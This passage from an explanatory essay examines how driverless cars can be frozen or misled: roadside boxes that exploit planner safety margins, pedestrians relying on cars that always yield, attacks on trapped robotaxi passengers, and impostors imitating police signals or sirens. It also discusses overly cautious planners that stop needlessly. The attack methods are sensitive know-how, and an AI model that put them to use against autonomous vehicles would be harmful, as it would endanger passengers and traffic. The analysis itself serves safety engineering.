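The faulty assumption is that the car always needs 40 centimetres between itself and a stationary object. A car of this width in the middle of a 2.7-metre lane has only about 30 centimetres between each side and the line. The planner allows this when the roadside is empty, but it requires more space beside a box than the lane provides.

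By the same calculation, a single box would leave the car at least 2.3 metres, so it would drive on, and even two boxes could not stop it in a lane wider than 2.91 metres. Autoware is much more vulnerable because it keeps 1.2 metres from any object. Wan and colleagues calculated that roadside objects could stop it on single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide.

### Tests in a simulator and a car park

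Wan and colleagues tested one flaw of each main type in a simulator with the complete driving software, repeating the runs more than ten times. Autoware stopped about ten metres before two boxes and was still there half an hour later. Apollo waited at an empty junction beside two parked bicycles, and the timeouts that should have ended the wait failed to do so. In the third test, a following car made Apollo miss its lane change and its best route.

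They also collected real sensor data in a car park, using a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a marked lane 3.5 metres wide. For safety, a person drove the car while the team ran Autoware's detection and planning software on the data. The software detected both objects correctly and issued a stop decision in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw persists despite real sensor noise, but the test was incomplete because the software never controlled the car.

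These stops resemble rule exploitation because correcting the car's list of objects would not prevent any of them. But the rule itself is wrong here, whereas a traffic cone triggers a rule that the car ought to follow. A box that fell off a lorry would stop the car just as an attacker's box would, so engineers can fix these flaws without judging who placed an object or why.

Fixing them involves the same trade-off as with cones, because a smaller safety margin could cause collisions elsewhere. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows. If Apollo halved its margin to 20 centimetres at walking pace, the two boxes would leave 2.3 metres of usable width and the car could creep through. They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, but this seems less promising because a narrow street on bin day would look much the same.

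### Learned planners and commercial robotaxis

Wan and colleagues tested hand-written rules because learned planners were still experimental in 2022. Waymo now relies on a large learned model, which need not contain a hard-coded 40-centimetre margin. A model that has learned from human drivers has presumably also encountered many bins. This flaw is therefore less likely in a learned planner, but the model could develop odd hesitations of its own, which nobody could find by reading its code. A separate safety check could also bring the problem back if it rejected every path that broke a fixed margin.

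PlanFuzz could also be adapted to learned planners. Wan and colleagues propose replacing the code-based distance with the model's gradient, which shows how its output changes when an object moves slightly. The invariants could stay the same, because they describe the road and the desired behaviour without reference to the software.

There is little direct evidence so far. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two learned driving models, UniAD and VAD, in more than 500 scenes based on real traffic. Both scored worse and completed fewer drives when surrounding cars cut in or braked suddenly. Those are real hazards, so we cannot infer from this result how the models would react to a harmless box.

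Another recent attack has a similar effect but exploits a different fault. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a camouflaged vehicle appeared to drift sideways, and the car behind stopped trying to overtake it. The error in the vehicle's perceived position grew to 1.16 metres over three frames. Correcting that position would have solved the problem, so the fault was not in the planner. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that attacks on learned systems have had "very limited investigation" in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions affect what it senses next.

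Tools developed since PlanFuzz address related problems. The closest is *Decictor* (2024), which changes a scene while leaving the best path open, then checks whether Apollo still chooses that path. *STCLocker* (2025) tests for deadlock, in which vehicles wait for one another and none moves. *SafePlanner* (2026) tests planner safety, so it looks more for dangerous decisions than for overly cautious ones. No one seems to have searched systematically yet for harmless objects that freeze a learned planner.

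The best evidence about commercial robotaxis in *Too Afraid to Drive* is a passenger's video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that were not blocking its road. The display inside the car showed the cones correctly. Remote assistance intervened twice and made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come out. Wan and colleagues suspect a planning flaw, but Waymo gave no official explanation. Wan and colleagues also confirmed that all seven Apollo flaws existed in version 6.0, then the latest public release, though Baidu's robotaxis may run different code. Some commercial cars probably share the general weakness, but there is no good evidence that they have these nine flaws.

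### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is arguably the safe way for a planner to fail, and Ziwen Wan, the lead author, partly agrees. He told UCI News, his university's press office, that planners are cautious for a good reason, since nobody wants driverless vehicles "rolling around, out of control". On a quiet street, stopping unnecessarily for cones does less harm than failing to stop when necessary.

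Stopping is much harder to justify in a lane with moving traffic. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 42 metres before braking and needs roughly another 55 metres to stop. On a curved exit ramp, the driver may not see that far ahead, so a self-driving car that waits there risks a collision as well as delay.

Braking can be dangerous even before the car stops. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of LiDAR deception, found that a false obstacle caused an emergency stop when it appeared late, but gave the car time to slow down first when it appeared earlier. The paper treats both stops as hazardous. A real but harmless object could also cause an emergency stop if the planner reacted to it late.

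An accidental shutdown in Wuhan showed how unnecessary stops can endanger and strand passengers on fast roads. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic because of what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The suspected failure triggered safety stops, and there were minor collisions but no injuries (Caixin Global, 2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides (The Republic). Others waited for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

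A stopped car can also hold up emergency crews, as one did in Austin, and Wan and colleagues warn that an attacker could stage the attack on a road outside a fire station. In a July 2026 letter to driverless-car developers, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, rejected the idea that impeding an emergency vehicle was a "minor software anomaly". The incidents in the letter include cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters and cars that drove straight into emergency scenes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

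The safest fallback therefore depends on the road. If a car can reach a lay-by or an empty parking space, stopping there does little harm. On a single-lane road with a box on either side, there may be nowhere to pull over. Creeping past at walking pace while using its sensors to check for people would then usually be safer than blocking the lane for half an hour.

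## Pedestrians and drivers who rely on the car to yield

A person can stop a self-driving car just by walking in front of it. In 2016 Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted that this could slow city traffic badly. In his paper "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities", which came out in print in 2018, he argues that people hold back at the kerb because a driver might not stop, and that a car certain to stop removes that reason.

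Stepping out just because the car will stop is rule exploitation, but hardly anyone would want to remove the rule.

### A game of chicken at the kerb

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies this game to a pedestrian and a driver who meet at a crossing. The pedestrian can step out or wait, and the driver can yield or keep going.

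Suppose that getting through without delay is worth 1 unit to either the pedestrian or the driver. A collision is worth −10,000 units to the pedestrian and −1,000 to the driver, who faces repairs, guilt and legal trouble. Each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff first.

| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −10,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

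A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player could improve on by changing their own choice alone. This table has two equilibria without random choices: the pedestrian steps out and the driver yields, or the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going. Local custom helps determine which one occurs. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* cites Rome, where residents cross calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate. On most streets, according to Millard-Ball, pedestrians yield even when they have the right of way.

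They do so because they can't be sure about the driver. If *p* is the probability that the car fails to stop, stepping out has an expected value of

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10,000,

while waiting is worth nothing. Stepping out therefore pays only if *p* is below 1/10,001, or about 1 in 10,000. If one driver in 1,000 is drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, stepping out has an expected value of about −9. A sensible pedestrian waits, even though 999 of those 1,000 drivers would have stopped.

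If a car always yields, *p* is zero and stepping out always gains the pedestrian 1 unit. The right-hand column of the table disappears, and so does the equilibrium in which the pedestrian waits. Even if the car failed to stop once in a million times, stepping out would still gain 0.99 units on average.

The car loses a little time at each encounter, and on a busy street it could lose so much that it hardly moves. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". He also expected cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane more often, and self-driving cars to cut in front of one another because each could rely on the other to brake.

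His argument only works if the car has room to brake. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) makes this condition more exact by defining a "trust zone", the range of distances at which the car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way unaided. For a car two metres wide that reacts in half a second on a dry road, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second, the trust zone at 20 km/h runs from about 5 metres, the car's stopping distance, to about 8 metres, the distance the pedestrian needs to get clear. At 50 km/h the car needs about 21 metres to stop, but the pedestrian can get clear if it is 20 metres away, so there is no trust zone. On these rough figures, stepping out and relying on the car to brake works only on slow streets, although someone standing in the lane in plain view can still stop a faster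 car.

### Restoring a small threat

If a guarantee that the car will stop causes the problem, weakening that guarantee should solve it. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) worked out how much weaker it would have to be. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point over a series of turns. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square or two. Both want to save time, and both lose heavily if they collide.

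Let *y* and *x* be the distances of the car and the pedestrian from the meeting point. The value of each position comes from the four positions that could follow it:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| Car fast | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

These four values form a small game of chicken, and *v*(*y*, *x*) is each player's expected value at equilibrium. A computer calculates *v*(*y*, *x*) by working backwards from the possible endings, where someone has passed or the two have collided.

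When the two are evenly matched, each is unlikely to yield at first, but its chance of yielding on each turn rises towards one half as they get closer. As soon as only one of them slows down, the other goes first. The chance that neither yields in time becomes very small but never reaches zero. Fox and his co-authors conclude that the best strategy for both must include some probability of a collision, at least when they can signal only by how they move.

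The simple table gives a similar result. Waiting would be the pedestrian's better choice only if the car kept going in more than 1 in 10,001 encounters. A fleet with a million such encounters a week would have to refuse to yield in about 100 of them. Most of those pedestrians would presumably have learned to wait, but the threat is credible only if the company is prepared to hit those who haven't.

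Camara and Fox accept this objection, which rules out using collisions as the threat. They call the idea "undesirable and unethical" and warn that a court might treat a programmed collision as premeditated, so a resulting death could count as murder.

Camara and Fox suggest replacing the rare, terrible penalty with a mild and frequent one. In their worked example, a penalty of 2 units would deter people if the car imposed it on more than half of those who stepped out. They mention sounding the horn and spraying water, but their main proposal is for the car to make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by driving into their personal space, which extends to about 1.2 metres.

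A car that frightens people who deliberately block it could do the same to a child, a partially sighted person or someone who walks slowly, because it cannot easily tell them apart. Britain's Law Commissions asked in 2018 whether automated vehicles should ever "edge through pedestrians" who block them. They admitted that this would be "controversial" and had reached no conclusion, according to London Reconnections' *Law Commission asks if driverless cars can nudge pedestrians*. PACTS, a British transport safety council, replied that the vehicles must make pedestrians feel safe, for example by not passing close to them (Norbury, in *PACTS Response to Law Commission*). A car that followed this principle could not make people uncomfortable as a penalty for blocking it.

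### How people behave in experiments

Millard-Ball's prediction came from a model. He told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that he wanted to step in front of a self-driving car but always noticed them too late. Michieli and Badia (2018) built similar games in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* and ran them in simulation. Simulations can check the mathematics but not whether real people would behave that way.

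Camara, Fox and their colleagues therefore tried Sequential Chicken on people. Volunteers first played it as a board game, then walked towards each other in pairs in a laboratory while a LiDAR tracked them. Only 11% of the walkers' moves departed from the model's best strategy. But the pairs behaved as if a collision were no worse than a delay of about three seconds, probably because they were safe and treated the exercise as a contest. When volunteers met a virtual car in a headset, they would accept almost any delay to avoid a collision. This more realistic result suggests that people hold back when they think a car might hit them.

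In the first test with a real vehicle, Soni and Fox (*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, 2026) asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small self-driving vehicle with a safety passenger on board. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take tiny steps to match. It used Sequential Chicken to decide when to slow down, and did not always yield.

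In 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments, the two would have collided if neither had changed speed. Hardly anyone had yielded by the time they were four metres from the meeting point, but nearly everyone had by the time they reached it, and the model fitted this pattern closely. It again estimated that a collision was as bad as a three-second delay. With a vehicle this slow, that figure may mostly reflect the discomfort of a near miss.

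Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested moments. The experimenter kept the contests fairly even by starting the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, so the 57% is weak evidence of who would win on a real street.

The result most relevant to Millard-Ball's argument was a by-product of the study's design. The safety passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing whether the passenger would stop the vehicle and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three cases in 540 crossings are weak evidence, but these volunteers did act more aggressively because they trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle.

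### How people behave on the street

Evidence from ordinary traffic is thinner. Camara and Fox cite a 2017 questionnaire and a 2019 video analysis of automated vehicles as evidence that pedestrians may exploit a vehicle once they understand that it always stops. The questionnaire is limited evidence, since people don't always do what they expect to do. *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises a separate video analysis of self-driving cars in real traffic, where the cars' stop-start movements led to brief stand-offs because nobody knew who would go first. The people involved seem to have been confused rather than exploiting the cars.

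Other drivers can exploit the same caution by cutting in. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders said that conservative driving made their cars vulnerable to this, and one said that drivers in Wuhan "won't necessarily yield to you". This is plausible, but drivers cut in front of ordinary taxis too. Stronger evidence would come from comparing how often drivers cut in front of robotaxis and ordinary taxis on the same roads, or at least from asking the drivers.

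### Blocking a car with passengers inside

Some people stop a robotaxi to reach the passengers. In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding through San Francisco in a Waymo with two other people when a man crossed in front of it, turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*.

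The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. The police arrived shortly after.

In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, but left after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson said he had felt safe, partly because the car's cameras were recording the men and partly because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Amina Green, the passenger whom two men harassed in San Francisco in 2024, felt "like a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than a ride-hailing service.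 But Fulop said he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changed its policy. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported another case of vandalism that left a passenger helpless.

Waymo called the attack on Fulop's car a "rare occurrence". The company provided 15 million trips in 2025, so even 100 such attacks in a year would be one in 150,000 trips, though that low rate does little to help a passenger who is trapped.

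Millard-Ball's game does not cover these cases, because its pedestrian wants to cross and then leaves. An attacker gains from every minute the car stays, so the delay has no natural end. A mild penalty like a horn would probably not deter a man who is already punching the windows.

The car had plenty of evidence that this was not a normal crossing. The man had turned back, stayed beside the car and hit it, and the passengers were on the phone to Waymo. But that evidence would not have justified running him over. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to escape even if it might hit him. A taxi driver who feared being killed might do that, and a court might excuse it, but a company would have to write the decision into its software in advance. The slow reverse suggested for cars ringed by cones would be more defensible,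 but it would have been useless against five men on all sides of the car.

### What might hold people back

Habit and courtesy probably explain much of why pedestrians have not brought Waymo's service to a halt by stepping in front of its cars. Most people don't reconsider the risk each time they cross, and many would feel rude walking out in front of a car with someone inside. But people developed these habits around human drivers and could lose them as they get used to cars that always stop.

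Uncertainty about which cars drive themselves could be a stronger restraint. Millard-Ball's argument assumes that people can tell, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. If they can't, and human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times while self-driving cars never fail, then in the worked example stepping out would be worth the risk only once about 90% of cars drove themselves. This doesn't protect Waymo much, since its cars have conspicuous roof sensors. And people who learn to step out in front of robotaxis may do the same to a human driver by mistake. Researchers who simulate mixed traffic similarly warn in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that inconsistency between self-driving and human-driven cars could cause more crashes during the transition.

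Cameras and prosecution should work better against attackers than against people who merely cross, because an attacker risks a serious charge and the car records him from several angles. Prosecutors would have little interest in someone who makes a robotaxi wait three seconds. Even so, the cameras did not stop the five men in Los Angeles, and prosecutors in Denver had charged nobody after about 30 attacks with cones and eggs.

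Cities could also change the streets. Millard-Ball describes one future in which they remove crossings, put fences along the pavement and fine more jaywalkers. In another, they give central streets to pedestrians and let cars drop passengers at the edge. The fences would protect traffic speeds by making walking worse, and PACTS opposes placing new restrictions on pedestrians to accommodate automated vehicles. Pedestrian streets seem the better choice where so many people cross that cars would barely move anyway.

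### More assertive driving

In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

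Residents had noticed the difference. One rider who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck now thinks they handle it as well as an Uber driver. Other people described rolling stops and an unsignalled lane change, and in September 2025 police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Waymo said that its cars are designed to stop fully at stop signs, and Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers over 100 million miles, many of which they must have driven before the change.

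Assertive driving should help most against other drivers. A driver who tries to cut in also stands to lose from a collision, and a robotaxi can close a gap or take its turn at a junction without threatening pedestrians. A robotaxi that does this will give way less often, and drivers will have less reason to expect it to.

Waymo's more assertive driving does much less to deter pedestrians who rely on the car to yield. When Marc Schreiber used a crossing in San Francisco, a Waymo waited until he was out of its way, but began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. This took him "off guard", which is in effect the kind of mild discomfort that Camara and Fox propose, though Waymo may only have meant to save time. In March 2026 SFist found that the cars drove more like humans but remained very cautious when pedestrians were near a crossing. Waymo's reply to Fulop on the support line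 was consistent with that. A person can still keep a Waymo in place by standing in front of it, although the cars may now wait less time behind a lorry.

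## Imitating police officers, emergency vehicles and official messages

On 20 November 2026 Waymo announced a recall because one of its robotaxis had stopped for a police officer and then moved off too soon. The fault concerned manual traffic control, in which a person, usually a police officer, directs traffic with hand signals that override lights and signs. A car that follows these signals more faithfully is safer around real officers but may also be easier to fool, because it has to judge authority by appearance and movement, which other people can copy.

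### The officer out of sight

Waymo's NHTSA filing 26E087000 describes a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a jokey enthusiasts' site, but a shorter Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees with its account.

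The car had correctly detected the officer and the gesture. Once the officer was out of view, it apparently returned to its ordinary rule for a clear junction, although the signal to wait was probably only seconds old. Tracking, which keeps a stop sign in the car's memory when the car fails to detect it in a frame, would not fully solve this. An officer's order stays in force even if the officer leaves to deal with another lane, so the software has to store the order separately from the person who gave it.

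Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The other recall that day concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson called the two filings "standard steps" in the company's safety work.

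Waymo had already recalled its cars once for a similar fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were about to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Recognising an order to stop may be easier than working out when it has ended. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

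### A traffic break on Interstate 280

On the day Waymo finished the hand-signal update, one of its cars tried to pass a traffic break in the San Francisco area. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can overtake. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this usually opens a gap in traffic where crews can clear debris or a crash.

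Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating before officers closed the gap. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the California Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the car and that it then stayed back with the other traffic. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

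Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* gives a more dramatic account, in which the car tries to speed past in the left lane with road workers standing ahead. The Highway Patrol, which is the better source for what its officers were doing, said they were clearing debris, and even Jalopnik's article says they stopped the car from getting by. California's motor vehicle regulator cited the incident when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

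The car may well have detected the patrol cars accurately, since it didn't hit them. But it seems to have lacked a rule that drivers should stay behind patrol cars weaving across the road. Hogan points out that the police were enforcing a temporary speed limit that no sign displayed. His first traffic break confused him too, but he slowed down because common sense told him that the officer didn't want to be overtaken.

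### Why more obedience helps impostors

A company can correct these failures by making its cars treat more signals as orders or obey them for longer, but either change also helps impostors control the cars.

If the updated car stays stopped after it loses sight of an officer, a prankster who looks convincing could raise a hand, walk behind a lorry and leave the car waiting. The old software would probably have driven on soon after the prankster disappeared. The prankster would not have to stay at the scene, unlike someone who blocks a robotaxi with their body.

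The car therefore needs a rule for when the order ends. It could wait for a new signal, watch whether neighbouring traffic has started to move, or ask remote staff after a fixed time. A short time limit could cause another crash like the one on 8 May if a bus hid an officer for longer than expected, while a long one would let a prankster delay the car for longer with the same effort. Neither AutoSpies nor Reuters explains which method Waymo chose.

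In a traffic break, a police car weaves slowly between lanes with its lights flashing to hold back the traffic behind it. If a self-driving car must never pass a vehicle doing this, anyone who fits flashing lights to a private car and drives the same way could hold back every robotaxi behind them. The rule is still worth having, because workers may be standing on the stretch of road that the police have cleared.

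### How a car recognises a traffic director

Waymo claimed in 2016 that its cars could respond to cyclists' hand signals. In February 2019 it published a video of a car obeying an officer at a junction without working traffic lights, according to Fudzilla's *Waymo's self-driving car can follow hand signals* (2019). The company has not published the details of its method, but a typical research system works like this:

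1. The perception software finds a person in the camera image and locates their joints, such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists.
2. It rescales the resulting stick figure, so that the person's height and distance from the car matter less.
3. It follows the joints from frame to frame, because a raised hand could be the start of a greeting or a command to stop.
4. A classifier compares the movement with examples it has learned from and gives it a label, such as "stop" or "go".

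In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) used 76 measurements from the joints of pedestrians filmed in real traffic to sort gestures into "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "no gesture". Their system was right 87% of the time, and hand position and speed were especially useful for telling the gestures apart. Newer systems treat the body as a graph, with joints as points and limbs as the links between them. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) applies this general approach to Chinese traffic police gestures and emphasises reliability, since a missed stop command can directly affect the planner.

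Some published scores are higher. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on what cars should do when stopping isn't safe, cites a system that correctly interpreted traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly nine metres in that time, which is acceptable if the officer is visible from far enough away. But researchers tested such systems under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures. Real officers also point with torches, beckon with two fingers or wave while talking into a radio.

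Training data for recognising police gestures is scarce. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, found only one public collection. It consists of 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese police signals. The labels deliberately start late to give a model more time, which could teach it to respond late. A model trained on these videos also learns to accept signals from people who are only acting as police officers, so recognising a gesture can't establish that the person making it has authority.

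General-purpose vision-language models might make better use of the whole scene, but the early evidence is discouraging. In one example from *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025), models without special training failed to understand a man signalling a driver to stop with one arm. This was a preliminary test, and models have improved a great deal since. Some of the difficulty arises because people near roads also raise their hands to adjust their clothes, as *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) notes.

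### Signs of authority

After recognising a "stop" signal, the car still has to determine whether the person is addressing it and has the authority to stop it. It can use the person's clothing and position, nearby vehicles, and how other drivers respond.

Clothing is probably the most obvious clue that someone has authority to direct traffic, and one of the easiest to copy. A reflective jacket is ordinary workwear, and fancy-dress shops sell police uniforms. A strict test for uniforms would also reject some people with real authority. American police agencies dress differently from one another, an officer in heavy rain may wear a plain waterproof over the uniform, and school crossing guards and road workers don't dress as police.

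Someone standing in the middle of a junction and facing the traffic is more likely to be directing it than someone on the pavement. But an impostor can stand there too, and the danger of doing so may make him more convincing. A patrol car with its lights on is harder to imitate than a police jacket, but a real officer on foot may have parked round the corner, and a prankster could stand near a patrol car that officers had left at an unrelated incident.

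Other drivers' behaviour is useful evidence because the impostor doesn't control it directly. If ten human drivers obey the person, the robotaxi has some reason to do the same. But the same costume may have fooled all ten, and on an empty street there are no other drivers to follow.

These clues are stronger together than separately, but a careful impostor can supply several at once. None of these clues shows that the person works for a police force. *When Stopping Fails* also notes that self-driving cars respond inconsistently to doubts about a person's authority.

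Whether a costume deceives the car's perception depends on how the car labels the wearer. The label "police officer" is false, and correcting it by hand should let the car drive on. If the label is "person in a reflective jacket signalling stop", it is accurate, and the impostor has exploited the car's rule for responding to such a person. The T-shirt with a stop sign was hard to classify for the same reason.

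No one appears to have documented a case of someone impersonating a police officer to direct a driverless car. Hogan asks what would happen if someone who wasn't an officer waved a robotaxi through a red light, but gives no example. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because if the car obeyed and nothing went wrong, the passenger might never find out that the officer was fake.

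### Many gestures and few officers

A system can be right about most people and still obey a lot of the wrong ones. Imagine 1,000 people gesturing at cars, of whom 100 have authority to direct traffic. The system accepts 95% of the people with authority and 5% of the rest:

- 95% of 100 = 95 people with authority
- 5% of 900 = 45 people without it

It accepts 140 people, of whom 45 (32%) have no authority. This share is high despite the low error rate for unauthorised people because they outnumber authorised people nine to one.

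These numbers are invented. The 87% and 97% from the gesture studies can't replace them, because those studies measured whether a system recognised the gesture, not whether the person had the right to make it.

Suppose that, after a recall like Waymo's, engineers loosen the system in this example so that it accepts 99 of the 100 people with authority but also wrongly accepts 10% of the others, up from 5%. It then accepts 189 people, of whom 90 (48%) have no authority. If the engineers instead tighten the system so that it accepts 80% of people with authority and only 1% of those without, the unauthorised share of those accepted falls to 10%, but the car ignores 20 real traffic directors.

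Taking context into account can work better than either adjustment. At a junction where the lights have failed, perhaps half of the people gesturing at cars have authority. The original system would then accept 475 people with authority and 25 without, so only 5% of the accepted signals would be false. A car could reasonably give more weight to a gesture after a power cut than to the same gesture at a working green light.

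Most of the 45 people in the first calculation would presumably mean no harm, and might be hailing a taxi or waving to a friend. A deliberate impostor copies the features that the system looks for, so the system could accept him almost as often as it accepts real officers (95%), even if it rarely mistakes ordinary pedestrians for officers.

### "Stop" and "go"

The car doesn't need the same confidence for every order, because the mistakes have different costs.

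| Signal | If the car obeys an impostor | If the car ignores a real officer |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | It loses time | It may hit someone the officer is protecting |
| "Go" against a red light | It may drive into crossing traffic | It holds up traffic |

The threshold worked out for traffic cones also applies to "stop". If *p* is now the probability that the person has authority, *D* the harm of a delay and *H* the harm of a probable collision, the car should obey when *p* is above *D* / (*D* + *H*). For "go" against a red light the costs change places, so the car should move only if

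*p* > *H* / (*D* + *H*).

If a collision is a thousand times worse than a delay, the car should obey "stop" when the chance that the person has authority is above about 0.1%, and "go" only when it is above about 99.9%. In the first worked example, an accepted signal had a 68% chance of being genuine, so the car should stop if signalled to, but should not run a red light.

The 99.9% threshold is too strict in practice, because a car that obeys "go" can creep forward and use its own sensors to stop again if another vehicle approaches. If these checks reduced the expected harm to ten times that of a delay, the threshold would fall to about 91%. The 68% would still be too low, but the 95% from the junction with failed lights would be enough. Relying too heavily on such checks is risky, though, because the sensors of the car in the 8 May crash had also shown a clear junction.

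Obeying a "stop" order from almost anyone is still risky, especially when a passenger is trapped in the car or the road is fast. A low threshold for obeying is therefore more suitable for stopping at a junction than for staying there for ten minutes. As the wait gets longer, the car should look for better evidence that the order was genuine.

### Sirens and flashing lights

An impostor can also imitate an emergency vehicle. California drivers must pull over to the right and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on and a red light showing. A robotaxi can check whether these two signals agree.

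A recorded siren played through a loudspeaker imitates only the sound of an emergency vehicle. Waymo's cars use microphones to judge a siren's direction, so the software could also check whether the source moves like a vehicle and whether flashing lights appear. If the sound stays in one place and no vehicle comes, it is probably not an ambulance. But the car can't wait for all this evidence before reacting, because a siren is most useful while the ambulance is still round a corner. It would make sense for the car to slow down and leave room when the siren starts, then pull over fully once the lights appear or the sound gets close.

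Lights without a siren are more ambiguous. Police often leave them flashing on a parked car to protect a crash scene, where a self-driving car should pass slowly or take another route. A private car with imitation lights and a siren is harder still to identify, because its sound, lights and movement are all consistent with a real police car. Checking for police markings would help only a little, since police also use unmarked cars.

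Fake police cars are a familiar danger to human drivers, who can phone the emergency number and drive slowly to a busy place before stopping. A robotaxi passenger can also make the call but can't choose where the car stops. The company could program its cars to signal that they are complying, continue slowly to a well-lit street and connect the passenger to support staff. Real officers might take this for a refusal to stop, so the company would have to agree on the routine with the police first.

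Real officers may also need to get into the car. California's rules require companies to give first responders access to a manual override, which would have helped the Austin officer who had to move a Waymo out of an ambulance's way. An impostor with that access could drive away with a passenger inside. The override therefore needs a stricter identity check than an order to stop does, but the check must be quick if an ambulance is waiting.

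### Orders to a whole fleet

California has also given emergency officials a way to direct robotaxis without standing in the road. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

In California, an official can now send a company an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area on the map for its cars to avoid. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. An amended version of California's 2023–2024 bill *CA AB1777* would require a dedicated emergency phone line and a device in each car that lets officials nearby talk to a remote worker.

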